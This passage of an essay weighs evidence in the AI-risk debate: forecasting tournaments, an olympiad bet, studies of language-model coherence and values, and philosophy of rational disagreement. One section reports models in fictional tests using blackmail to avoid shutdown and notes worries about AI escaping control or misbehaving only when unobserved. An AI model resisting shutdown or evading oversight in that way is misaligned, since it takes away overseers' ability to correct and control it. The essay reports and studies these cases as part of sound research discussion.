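Causal claims and forecasts make up about two-thirds of the roots but less than two-fifths of the premises. Each conclusion appears in many of the 9,182 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and Koçak and colleagues resampled the conclusions to estimate the uncertainty. The excess of causal disagreements is 11.5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 6.4 to 16.9.

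One of their examples compares LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent. LeCun expects AI to get smarter gradually, starting at about the level of a cat, so that developers can add guardrails along the way. He points out that engineers made turbojets safe by refining them over decades, and he thinks people could use well-behaved AIs against any that went rogue. Yampolskiy likens permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure.

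The models found seven disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy and traced four of them to a fifth, over whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The other two were also root disagreements, over whether good AIs could make a failure recoverable and whether the long history of countermeasures to new technologies applies to a risk that allows no second chance. Their dispute fits a contrast of method fairly well, since LeCun relies on the history of engineering and Yampolskiy on an argument about what is impossible.

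### The same kinds of premise on both sides

The corpus as a whole fits the contrast much less well. After adjusting for topic, profession, gender and date, Koçak and colleagues found no reliable difference in the kinds of premises pessimists and optimists used. If pessimists argued from principles and optimists from the record, pessimists would use a larger share of causal and definitional premises and a smaller share of factual ones. Causal premises made up about 1 percentage point more of the pessimists' arguments than of the optimists', and factual premises about half a point less. The comparison pools every topic, including jobs and education, so it could have missed a difference confined to existential risk.

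Pessimists used longer arguments, as we might expect of people who trust reasoning with many steps. But after the same adjustments, they used only about 0.3 more premises per conclusion than optimists. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may simply have felt obliged to argue their case more fully.

These results count against the idea that worried people and sceptics present different kinds of argument. They are weaker evidence about trust, because the labels describe what a premise asserts, not why people believe it. The models labelled Yampolskiy's premise that perpetual motion is impossible as factual, although people believe it because of a very general theory. They also gave that label to LeCun's premise that the desire to dominate is inborn in social species, which is part of his theory of motives. Two people could therefore use the same proportion of factual premises while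 one relied on observation and the other on principles. Counting premises also doesn't show how much weight a speaker would give each one if it conflicted with the others.

Disputes about method are hard to see in this scheme because, as Koçak and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what justifies a belief. When the models labeled a disagreement as something outside the five types, the researchers reclassified it by hand. The chemist Lee Cronin and Nick Bostrom disagreed about whether the probabilities people assign are valid at all, and the researchers classed this as an evaluative disagreement, alongside disputes about morality.

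Koçak and colleagues' comparison of Yudkowsky with the investor Marc Andreessen is the clearest case of a disagreement over method. Andreessen calls arguments for existential risk unfalsifiable and self-contradictory, while Yudkowsky describes a specific way an AI could find security flaws and escape its developers' control. The models classified the two roots of the disagreement as factual and causal, but the researchers describe it as "partly a dispute about what kind of claim is admissible as evidence".

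Such complaints seem to be rare. Koçak and colleagues grouped the optimists' arguments about existential risk. In two, optimists dismissed predictions of doom as unfalsifiable speculation, in one they compared the predictions to a religion, and in three they said the predictions rest on models too simple for real AI. In ten others, they argued that current progress is narrow and gradual and won't lead to superintelligence soon. The pessimists' arguments were mixed too. In fourteen, pessimists relied on the familiar theory that a misaligned superintelligence would seek resources and have no place for humans, and in nine they started from the rapid progress of AI and the slower progress of safety.

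Koçak and colleagues think the debate about existential risk depends on design versus emergence, that is, whether AI is an artefact whose makers can anticipate its behaviour or a process that exceeds their foresight. They based this on their reading of the groups of arguments, not on a statistical test. Still, it suggests a rival common cause of people's views on AI risk. A person who thinks designers rarely foresee what complex systems will do might worry about dangerous goals, failing safety methods and slow institutions, whether that belief came from theory or from long experience with software.

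### Looking for dispositions among philosophers

Philosophers are a useful comparison because researchers have surveyed them on many questions and looked for a few tendencies behind the answers. For *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2013), Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 931 members of 99 leading departments on 30 questions, including whether God exists, whether the mind is physical and whether moral truths are objective. They scored each answer from −2 to 2 and ran a principal component analysis. This method finds weighted sums of the answers, called components, that capture as much of the variation between people as possible. If philosophers who say yes to one question usually say yes to two others, a single component can summarize their answers to all three.

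Bourget and Chalmers found seven components, five of which stayed much the same when they tried other methods. The largest, which they called anti-naturalism, correlated at 0.57 to 0.66 with belief in God, belief in a free will incompatible with determinism, the view that the mind is not physical, and the rejection of naturalism. Another, which they called rationalism, combined the beliefs that we can know some things independently of experience (0.79), that some statements are true purely because of what they mean (0.72), and that rationalism is right about knowledge (0.57).

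James grouped principles, religion and free will in one temperament. In this analysis, religion and free will belong to one component and trust in reason to another. The separation is partly an artefact, because Bourget and Chalmers used a procedure that forces components to be uncorrelated. In the original answers, rationalism does correlate with the rejection of naturalism, but the correlation of 0.36 is far too weak to predict either view reliably from the other.

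The rationalism component may not be a disposition, even though it resembles trust in theory. Its three main questions overlap in content, since philosophers often explain knowledge independent of experience by appealing to truths of meaning. The component could therefore reflect logical links between the answers. It also consists of the same opinions it would have to explain. Bourget and Chalmers make no claim about causes, and note that different questions might have produced different components. They also say that many people consider correlations of 0.1 or 0.2 too weak to support conclusions about underlying mechanisms. Field's correlation of −0.23 is only slightly stronger and comes from a much smaller sample.

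They also found that 39 per cent of specialists rejected the choice between empiricism and rationalism, for example by accepting both views or something in between. This was the highest rate for any of the 30 questions. AI researchers who are asked whether they prefer theory or data might reject that choice too.

Psychologists can avoid some of the circularity by measuring traits separately from opinions. In *The psychology of philosophy* (2021), Yaden and Anderson gave the same 30 questions to 314 philosophers, along with tests of personality, reasoning and attitudes to numbers. They did this partly to test James's two temperaments, and found little or no evidence that personality predicts philosophical views. However, they measured each of five personality traits with only two questions, and such short scales contain a lot of error. They also corrected strictly for the number of comparisons,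 which reduces false positives but makes modest effects easy to miss.

Reasoning style may matter a little. In *Great minds do not think alike*, philosophers who reasoned less reflectively were more likely to believe in God and less likely to think that science reveals the fundamental nature of the world. Some of these links remained after adjustment for education and for how people said they preferred to reason.

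Interest in numbers is the trait in Yaden and Anderson's study that comes closest to James's love of facts. They measured it with questions such as how helpful people find the tables and graphs in a newspaper story. Philosophers who scored higher were more likely to be naturalists and to think that the mind is physical, roughly as James would have predicted. But people who enjoy numbers may like theorems as much as trend lines, so the scale can't distinguish a taste for data from a taste for theory.

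## How well each method has predicted AI so far

A good record of predictions would be a better reason to trust theory or data than a preference for either. The record for AI is patchy because most forecasters mix the two methods and theorists have seldom attached dates or probabilities to their claims. But some forecasters did make numerical forecasts that others could later score.

### The 2022 tournament

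Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from which it later recruited the sceptics for its eight-week debate. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Participants could earn money by persuading others, yet few changed their minds.

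By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened on four AI questions.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
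| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. If the superforecasters relied mainly on historical base rates, as the sceptics in the later debate seemed to, this counts against using base rates to predict what AI can do. But the specialists also expected more from green technology than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts there were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. The specialists may therefore have done better on AI because they were more optimistic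 about technology in general. Across all the questions whose answers are now known, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Simple extrapolation did well. Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule of predicting that every trend would continue, or even a rule of predicting no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule. However, many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen, which favour both rules, so the rules' success is weak evidence about how to forecast an abrupt change.

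People who worry about AI can forecast trends well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people who made forecasts for 2025. Half of them expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as extinction above 10 per cent. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the best AI scored 40.7 per cent. They underestimated AI's score on a cybersecurity test by 20 points, partly because many had not extended the existing trend.

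Extrapolation would not have made their revenue forecast accurate, though. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to earn a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple, but even tripling the true starting figure of about $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Those who expected superhuman machines by 2030 were about as accurate overall as those who expected them later.

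### The olympiad forecasts

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano looked for a question they disagreed on that would soon have an answer. They found one in whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students write full proofs for six difficult problems. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 8 per cent, and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as at least 16 per cent. Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years, for which Yudkowsky gave no figure.

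In July 2025, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a Google DeepMind model had solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit. It scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold, and OpenAI reported the same score. Simon Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title as the announcement, noted that both systems had failed on the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. Christiano's 4 per cent forecast therefore seems to have held up, though only just. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that an AI solved all six problems the following summer.

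Christiano accepted that the gold-medal prediction had come true. He had written beforehand that this outcome would support Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict, and would suggest that his own estimates were too confident. But he did not think it would be much evidence about extrapolation, because AI had no olympiad record to extrapolate from. Forecasting a gold medal did not require a theory of idealized agents either. One commenter believed most people working in deep learning would have put the chance above 16 per cent.

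### What one answer is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one view over another. It is the probability that one view gave to the result, divided by the probability that the other view gave to it. Bayes' rule says how to use it:

new odds = old odds × P(result | view A) / P(result | view B)

Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal a probability of 16 per cent and Christiano had given it 8 per cent, so the win favoured Yudkowsky's view by a ratio of 2. It should raise a reader's probability that his view is the better one from 50 per cent to 67, or from 10 per cent to 18. Moving from 10 per cent to 90 means multiplying the odds by 81, which would take seven independent results that each favoured him by the same ratio. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour.

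Even a factor of 2 may be too large an update. Another commenter suggested 1.05, on the grounds that Christiano and Yudkowsky had each thought about the question for only a few hours, and their deeper theories may have had little to do with the bet. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update very much. If each success multiplied the odds by 1.05, it would take about 90 successes to raise a probability from 10 per cent to 90 per cent.

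In the tournament, the product of the specialists' four probabilities in the table is about 65 times the product of the superforecasters'. Multiplying the probabilities treats the answers as independent, which they clearly weren't, since language models that improve faster than expected will do better on all four tests. If the four together count as only one typical answer, the ratio is about 2.8. Both ratios compare two groups of people, and the organisers did not assign either group a method.

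### The theorists' expectations

In another of Ngo and Yudkowsky's 2021 conversations, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had made any predictions between about 2008 and 2015 of what AI would be able to do before it reached general intelligence. Yudkowsky couldn't think of any, and said his model wasn't supposed to supply such predictions except in rare cases. He counted GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as some evidence for a rival view held by Dario Amodei, who had made something like an advance prediction of it.

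Yudkowsky thought it would be "quite weird" if AIs could hold humanlike conversations and run their own companies for a long time while still being poor at science. A few years passed between fluent chatbots and a perfect olympiad score, which fits this fairly well, depending on what counts as a long time. He also doubted that developers could reach human level just by making GPT-3 much bigger. They have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning, so he can argue that they needed more than scale, though his opponents can reply that most of the progress still came from scale.

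Agent theory predicts more about what goals capable systems will have than about when those systems will arrive. Researchers can now compare real models with its claims about coherence, human values and the pursuit of unwanted goals.

### Coherence

People who accept the coherence arguments expected optimization to make capable systems more consistent. Shah had denied that the theorems imply anything so specific. In 2023, the physicist and AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein went further and proposed that more intelligent things tend to be less coherent. He called this the hot mess theory.

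Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes and asked which they preferred. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers then looked for cycles in these preferences, which a money pump could exploit. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three outcomes are circular. In the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent. Larger models' choices also fitted a utility function better, and the value they placed on a gamble came closer to the average value of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

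This looks like a success for the theorists. Sceptics can reply that the models were only choosing between letters, and that a utility function fitted to a fixed list may not predict other choices well. Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models acted on their preferences when answering freely. The largest models did so often but far from always, picking their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time.

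Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. If a model would rather fund a clinic than a museum, it should also choose a better clinic over the same museum. They took 100 of the earlier statements and wrote seven versions of each, from weakest to strongest. Each model compared every version with 30 other statements. A set of seven comparisons passed if strengthening the statement never made the model choose it less often.

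OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 41 per cent of the time without reasoning first and 59 per cent with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better in both conditions, at 54 and 74 per cent. Reasoning helped every version, but size did not reliably help. The test is strict because a single small dip means failure. Seven different choice rates in random order would pass only once in 5,040 times, so the models are far from random. However, a model that always chose the same side would also pass, so a high score does not prove that its choices depend on the difference between a good clinic and a better one.

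Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured something else. They gave models the same task many times and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance's share of the total error. They associate bias with the steady pursuit of a wrong goal and variance with accidents. An archer whose arrows always land 3 centimetres to the right of the target has a squared bias of 9 and no variance, so the error-incoherence is 0. If the arrows land 3 centimetres to the left or right equally often, there is no bias, the variance is 9, and the error-incoherence is 1.

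The models' errors became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or acted, across science questions, programming and safety tests. The effect of size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family of open models, larger versions were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal.

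*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this technical sense of incoherence differs from the ordinary one. For example, if a model's squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and its variance from 2 to 1, its error-incoherence rises from 20 to 50 per cent, even though the model has become less erratic. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* contends that the experiments are also consistent with other conclusions. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the measure groups together failures with different causes and remedies. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had clear right answers. They worry that if developers train a model towards a badly specified objective, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve.

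| Study | What counts as coherent | Effect of greater size or capability |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Choices between fixed outcomes fit a single ranking | More coherent |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Strengthening an option never makes it less popular | No consistent effect |
| Hägele and colleagues | Errors are the same on every attempt | More coherent on easy tasks, often less on hard ones |

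A theorist can take the first result as confirmation and say the other two measured noise that better training will remove, while a sceptic can point out that nobody has yet found a general rise in coherence. The results do rule out a simple version of each side's expectation, since capable models' responses are neither fully consistent nor unrelated to one another. They don't rule out the theorists' main claim, which is about much more capable systems.

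### Understanding human values

Many older thought experiments about AI involve a machine that gets an instruction disastrously wrong. Mazeika and colleagues recall one in which an AI has to make dinner, finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat. Current language models can easily predict that the family would not want this.

In *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argued that GPT-4's grasp of human values should have made some pessimists more optimistic. Aligning an AI requires a way to specify which outcomes are good. Writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, had treated this as a large part of the problem, because human values are complicated and leaving one out could be disastrous. But GPT-4 could already judge ordinary outcomes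 about as well as a person, and anyone could ask it to. Barnett concluded that specifying good outcomes had turned out easier than MIRI expected. He did not claim that alignment was solved, or that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people.

Yudkowsky replied that MIRI had always been concerned with getting an AI to share human values, which is different from getting it to understand them. Bostrom drew the same distinction in *Superintelligence* in 2014, before GPT-4, so the reply is not just an after-the-fact excuse. He imagined an AI that knows its programmers meant something else by its goal and pursues the goal anyway.

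Barnett still has a point about some of the older writing. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky described a device that makes any specified outcome happen. A man asks it to get his mother far away from a burning building, and the building explodes and throws her body clear. The device has no mind or motives, so the story is about how hard it is to specify a wish. This is less hard with a language model that can recognize the explosion as a terrible result. Defenders answer that a judge that is reliable in ordinary cases may fail when a powerful optimizer searches for outcomes that fool it. That worry is reasonable, but narrower than the one the story suggests.

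How much anyone should update depends on what worried them. If a pessimist and an optimist both gave a 95 per cent chance that capable AI would understand human values, the likelihood ratio is 1 and that outcome favours neither view. Someone who thought the main obstacle was specifying human values to an AI should have become less worried.

There is some evidence that a model's knowledge of ethics doesn't guarantee that it will care about ethics or behave well. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny any such preference when asked directly. But in experiments at Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model to give good advice about other people's dilemmas also improved its own conduct. Developers therefore seem able to use ethical knowledge to produce good behaviour,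 at least in present models.

### Unwanted goals

In tests using fictional scenarios, some models used blackmail to avoid being shut down, which fits Omohundro's predictions better than LeCun and Zador's. But Kutasov and colleagues largely eliminated this behaviour through training.

Mazeika and colleagues' results are also mixed. They asked models how much they would like a future in which one of their preferences had been reversed. Larger models expressed more dislike of big reversals, as Omohundro's argument suggests, although this doesn't mean they would act to prevent one. But larger models also expressed strong opposition to gaining power by coercion, and their moderate liking for other kinds of power did not grow with scale. Training on human ethical judgements gives a reason to expect this difference between coercive and other power, but instrumental convergence does not.

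Pessimists expected capable systems to acquire aims that nobody intended, and they can count the blackmail as an example. They can also argue that eliminating blackmail in tests is weak evidence that the problem is solved, because a very capable system might misbehave only when nobody could notice.

People who extrapolate from present systems can count the repair as a success for their approach. Barak had argued in 2025 that researchers could already develop and test safety methods on current models, and Anthropic did so. But Omohundro had made an exception for designers who take special care, so the repair doesn't refute him.

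A rate of misbehaviour also can't show whether a model has a lasting goal. A model with a rate of 50 per cent could always misbehave in half the test scenarios and never in the rest, which would look more like a settled policy. It could also misbehave half the time in each scenario, which would look more like the "hot mess" Hägele and colleagues describe.

### Sixty years of predictions

Forecasts of human-level AI go back much further than any of these tests. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when it would arrive. The experts disagreed widely, and their predictions looked much like those of non-experts and earlier predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, which had been a popular answer for decades.

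Armstrong and Sotala thought there were good reasons to expect such a poor record. People learn to predict well when they make many similar predictions and soon find out whether they were right. Someone forecasting the arrival of human-level AI gets one attempt and may wait decades for the result. Someone who always predicts that AI is twenty years away will also be right eventually. If AI matches the best human researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now expects, people who said "twenty years" in 2007 will look far-sighted, whatever their reasons.

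The early history doesn't favour one method over the other. In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, thought a small group of scientists could make significant progress on the main problems in one summer. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that researchers were wrong to extrapolate from their first successes, because human intelligence doesn't consist of following explicit rules. His theoretical argument was largely right about the programs of the time. But he also dismissed computer chess, and in 1967 he lost a game to a computer.

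### Questions without answers yet

The tournament gives little support for trusting people's views on whether AI is dangerous because they accurately forecast what it can do. The correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, so the better forecasters were not clearly more or less worried. With only 38 answers, however, a modest relationship could have gone unnoticed.

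Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. The researchers suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when there is less risk of an embarrassing result. Another possible explanation is that the most concerned participants expected AI to become dangerous only later, which would also lead them to make ordinary short-term forecasts.

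The forecasting questions that resolve first do little to distinguish the two sides. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, said in 80,000 Hours' *What superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that even the best question in the eight-week debate was expected to close only about one point of the 25-point gap. Two people can agree about every benchmark until 2030 and still disagree completely about what goals AI will have. Each new score is then equally likely under both views, so it doesn't favor either one, however accurate both people's forecasts are.

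We also can't learn much just by waiting. If each group's estimate of the risk by 2100 were spread evenly over the period, four years without a catastrophe would raise the odds that the sceptics are right by a factor of only about 1.015. The odds would rise even less if the danger begins only when AI surpasses people.

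## Whether trust in one method can be a rational starting point

The record of AI predictions is too thin to establish how far to trust theory about a catastrophe that hasn't happened. People therefore have to start from some degree of trust that the record doesn't determine. The argument that they may reasonably start from different degrees of trust has three premises.

1. Every prediction about future AI requires some weighting of theory, trends and past cases.
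2. No neutral evidence completely determines that weighting.
3. A person may therefore rationally hold any weighting that is coherent and open to revision.

The first premise is hard to deny, since ignoring theory means giving it a weight of zero. Refusing to make a prediction doesn't help much either. Nick Beckstead's *Common sense as a prior* (2013) describes people who say they are suspending judgement about whether anyone can improve the distant future, but act as if the expected effect were very close to zero. That is a strong and precise claim. Someone who declines to estimate the risk from AI, and then plans as if there were none, makes a similar claim.

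The second premise is true because testing a method already requires a method. If we judge theories about AI by their past predictions, we are extrapolating from those predictions, and we have to decide which of them resemble the current case. But the word "completely" matters, because evidence can still rule out some weightings, and a run of failed predictions should reduce anyone's trust in the theory behind them.

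The third premise is the weakest. An astrologer could give horoscopes nine-tenths of the weight, keep every credence consistent, and promise to reconsider after enough failures. To exclude the astrologer, we need a further limit on which starting weightings are reasonable. Openness to revision also comes in degrees. Suppose each successful prediction doubles the odds that theory is the better guide. Someone who starts at odds of 1 to 10 will favour theory after four successes, someone who starts at 1 to 1,000 will need ten, and someone who starts at exactly zero will never change their mind.

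### Uniqueness and permissivism

Philosophers have debated the third premise in a more general form. Uniqueness is the view that any body of evidence allows only one rational attitude toward any proposition. Permissivism is the view that evidence sometimes allows more than one. The current debate began with a 2005 paper by Roger White, who defended uniqueness. Smith (2023), in *Permissivism*, introduces the debate with a jury that has sat through a complicated trial, and asks whether the jurors could disagree about the verdict without any of them being irrational.

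Permissivists think that uniqueness demands too much precision. Smith asks whether there is just one rational credence that scientists will bring back the Tasmanian tiger before 2035. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, considers someone who sees one black raven after another. If uniqueness is true, there is an exact number of ravens, perhaps 28, at which it becomes rational to believe that all ravens are black. She doubts that reasoning well could reveal such a number. Rudolf Carnap tried to find rules that would fix a rational credence for every body of evidence, but he failed.

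White's main objection is that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. Suppose the evidence permits you either to believe a claim or to deny it. You could study the evidence, or you could pick at random between a pill that makes you believe the claim and a pill that makes you deny it. Either pill would leave you with a rational opinion, so it is hard to see why a permissivist should bother with the evidence.

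Schoenfield replies that people have epistemic standards, ways of getting from evidence to opinions, and that part of having a standard is expecting it to lead to the truth. You would refuse the pill because you expect your own standard to do better than a random choice, even if you accept that other standards are rational. You can't justify this expectation without using the standard, but neither can a believer in uniqueness who thinks their own standard is the only rational one.

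Similarly, a safety researcher can regard an engineer's distrust of theory as rational and still expect her own weighting of theory to be more accurate. But the astrologer also expects horoscopes to lead to the truth. Schoenfield defends only reasonable standards, and it is much easier to agree that astrology's standards are unreasonable than to say where the boundary lies.

Many disagreements need no such defence, because people rarely have exactly the same evidence. The philosopher Alvin Goldman noted that jurors who hear the same testimony still bring different life experiences to it. Similarly, an engineer who has spent ten years watching elegant ideas fail has evidence that a mathematician lacks. Schoenfield thinks this can't explain every case. Palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs have mostly read the same papers, and differences in their knowledge of unrelated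 subjects can't plausibly explain their disagreement.

### Truth and error

In *Evidence Can Be Permissive* (2014), a reply to White, Thomas Kelly suggested one reason people may rationally differ. William James had observed that we want to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that these goals conflict. Kelly thinks there is no single rational way to balance them.

A small calculation shows how this works. Let a true belief be worth 1, a false belief −L, and no belief 0. Believing a claim with probability p is worth p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive when

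p > L / (1 + L)

A person who thinks errors are as bad as truths are good (L = 1) believes anything more likely than not. A person who thinks errors are four times as bad (L = 4) requires a probability of 80 per cent. If both think a claim is 70 per cent likely, the first believes it and the second suspends judgement.

However, these two people agree about the probability, whereas people who disagree about AI risk give very different probabilities. Scoring rules for forecasts confirm the problem. Under a common rule, a forecaster who announces q receives a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. A forecaster whose credence is p minimizes the expected penalty by announcing p, even if every penalty is doubled. Horowitz, in *Epistemic Value and the “Jamesian Goals”*, examines whether James's two goals support permissivism, and Smith lists her among the critics of Kelly's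 strategy. The strategy could explain why one person says "I believe AI will kill us" and another with the same credence says "I don't know", but to explain different credences, a permissivist has to appeal to different standards or priors.

Smith distinguishes several versions of permissivism, and the defence of trust in theory needs a fairly demanding one. It has to apply to credences as well as to plain belief, and it has to allow people to recognize that their opponents are rational, since both sides know about the disagreement. But it only has to permit differences between people, so it needn't allow one person to trust theory when the conclusion is welcome and base rates at other times.

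However, Walker argues in *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* that permissivism cannot make all parties faultless in many philosophical disputes. The dispute about AI probably has the same problem, because many participants think their opponents' standards are mistaken, not merely different. For example, people who think arguments about idealized agents are worthless as evidence do not accept that it is rational to rely on them.

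### Stances

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen offered another way to defend a preference between methods. In *The Empirical Stance* (2002), he considered the empiricist slogan that experience is our only source of information about the world. If the slogan is a factual claim, empiricists should test its denial like any other hypothesis, but they use the slogan to dismiss rival views before testing them. He concluded that empiricism is a stance, a cluster of attitudes, values and commitments that may involve beliefs but doesn't consist of them. For example, empiricists admire the sciences and are impatient with demands for a deeper explanation of what experience has already shown.

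Distrust of theory about AI is often easier to understand as a policy than as a factual claim. If "never trust an untested argument about future AI" were a factual claim, it would itself be an untested argument about which methods will work on future AI. People can criticize a policy for its results or for conflicting with its holder's other aims, but they can't refute it as they would a forecast.

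The main objection is that stances are too easy to defend. Van Fraassen held that rationality requires little more than not sabotaging oneself by one's own standards, and a coherent astrologer meets that requirement. A stance about AI also affects other people. A company that dismisses warnings because of its stance exposes everyone else to the risk, and they can reasonably ask for a better justification than the coherence of the company's attitudes.

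### Arguments that are too easy to believe

Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) contains perhaps the best-known defence of ignoring arguments one can't answer. Alexander describes being convinced by Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric history of the ancient world, then by the rebuttals, and then by the replies to the rebuttals. Other cranks persuaded him just as easily, although their theories contradicted one another. He decided that on this subject, his being convinced by an argument was almost no evidence that it was correct, and that he should accept what most historians thought.

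It is sound Bayesian reasoning for a reader to give a convincing argument little weight if arguments for false conclusions often convince her too. Suppose she is convinced by 90 per cent of the arguments she meets for true conclusions and 60 per cent of those for false ones. Finding an argument convincing then multiplies the odds of its conclusion by 90/60, or 1.5, which raises a credence of 10 per cent only to about 14. If the two rates were equal, her credence shouldn't change at all. A specialist who is much harder to fool should raise hers more.

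Alexander later helped write AI 2027, so someone can hold this view of arguments and still be alarmed about AI. The view also applies to reassuring arguments. A reader who follows it keeps the opinion they had before hearing an argument, but many people had no considered opinion about AI.

Beckstead fills that gap by recommending that you start from what a broad group of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. He would choose the group by signs of trustworthiness that many people accept, such as academic or business success, because the people who impress us personally tend to share our blind spots. He imagines the world's cleverest creationist debating an ordinary high-school student who believes in evolution. The student would lose badly but should hardly change their mind, because they already knew that someone could out-argue them whichever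 side they took.

Beckstead also advises paying more attention to people's conclusions than to their stated reasons. Villagers in Java treated night-blind children by dripping the juice of roasted lamb's liver into their eyes. Visiting researchers couldn't see why this would help until they noticed that the villagers fed the rest of the liver to the children. Liver is rich in vitamin A, so the treatment was useful even though the eye drops weren't. Sceptics who give poor reasons for dismissing AI risk might likewise be relying on good judgement they can't explain.

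The proposal allows someone to depart from common sense if the trustworthy group would accept the departure after seeing the evidence. Beckstead considers the proposal weakest when a bet against conventional opinion risks little, could gain a lot and will soon be settled. That might describe a start-up, but not a forecast of catastrophe by 2100. On AI, however, prominent and successful people disagree with one another, so the common-sense prior is less definite than it is for evolution. Common sense may also deserve less trust on questions that few people have had a practical reason to get right.

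### The arithmetic of chains

Distrust of long arguments also has a simple mathematical basis. If an argument has six steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of being correct given the ones before it, the chance that all six are correct is

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

If an argument has six independent steps and each is 90 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all six are true is 53 per cent. At 95 per cent per step, it is 74 per cent. An argument can therefore easily be wrong somewhere even when every step looks probable.

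People make two mistakes with this calculation. The first is to ignore that each step's probability depends on the steps before it. If the first step has an 80 per cent chance and each of the other five is 95 per cent likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all six are true is 62 per cent, not 26. The second is to treat the chance that the argument is sound as the probability of its conclusion. The two are equal if the steps are events that must all happen before a catastrophe can, as Carlsmith intended. Otherwise, the conclusion can be true even if the argument fails. If it would still have a 10 per cent chance in that case, its overall probability is 0.262 + 0.738 × 0.1, or about 34 per cent.

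Several independent arguments can make a conclusion probable even when none of them does so alone. If three independent six-step arguments each have a 26 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.74³, or about 60 per cent. People who argue that AI is dangerous can say they have several such arguments, since the ones from instrumental convergence, from counting the goals an AI could have and from competition between companies don't all use the same premises.

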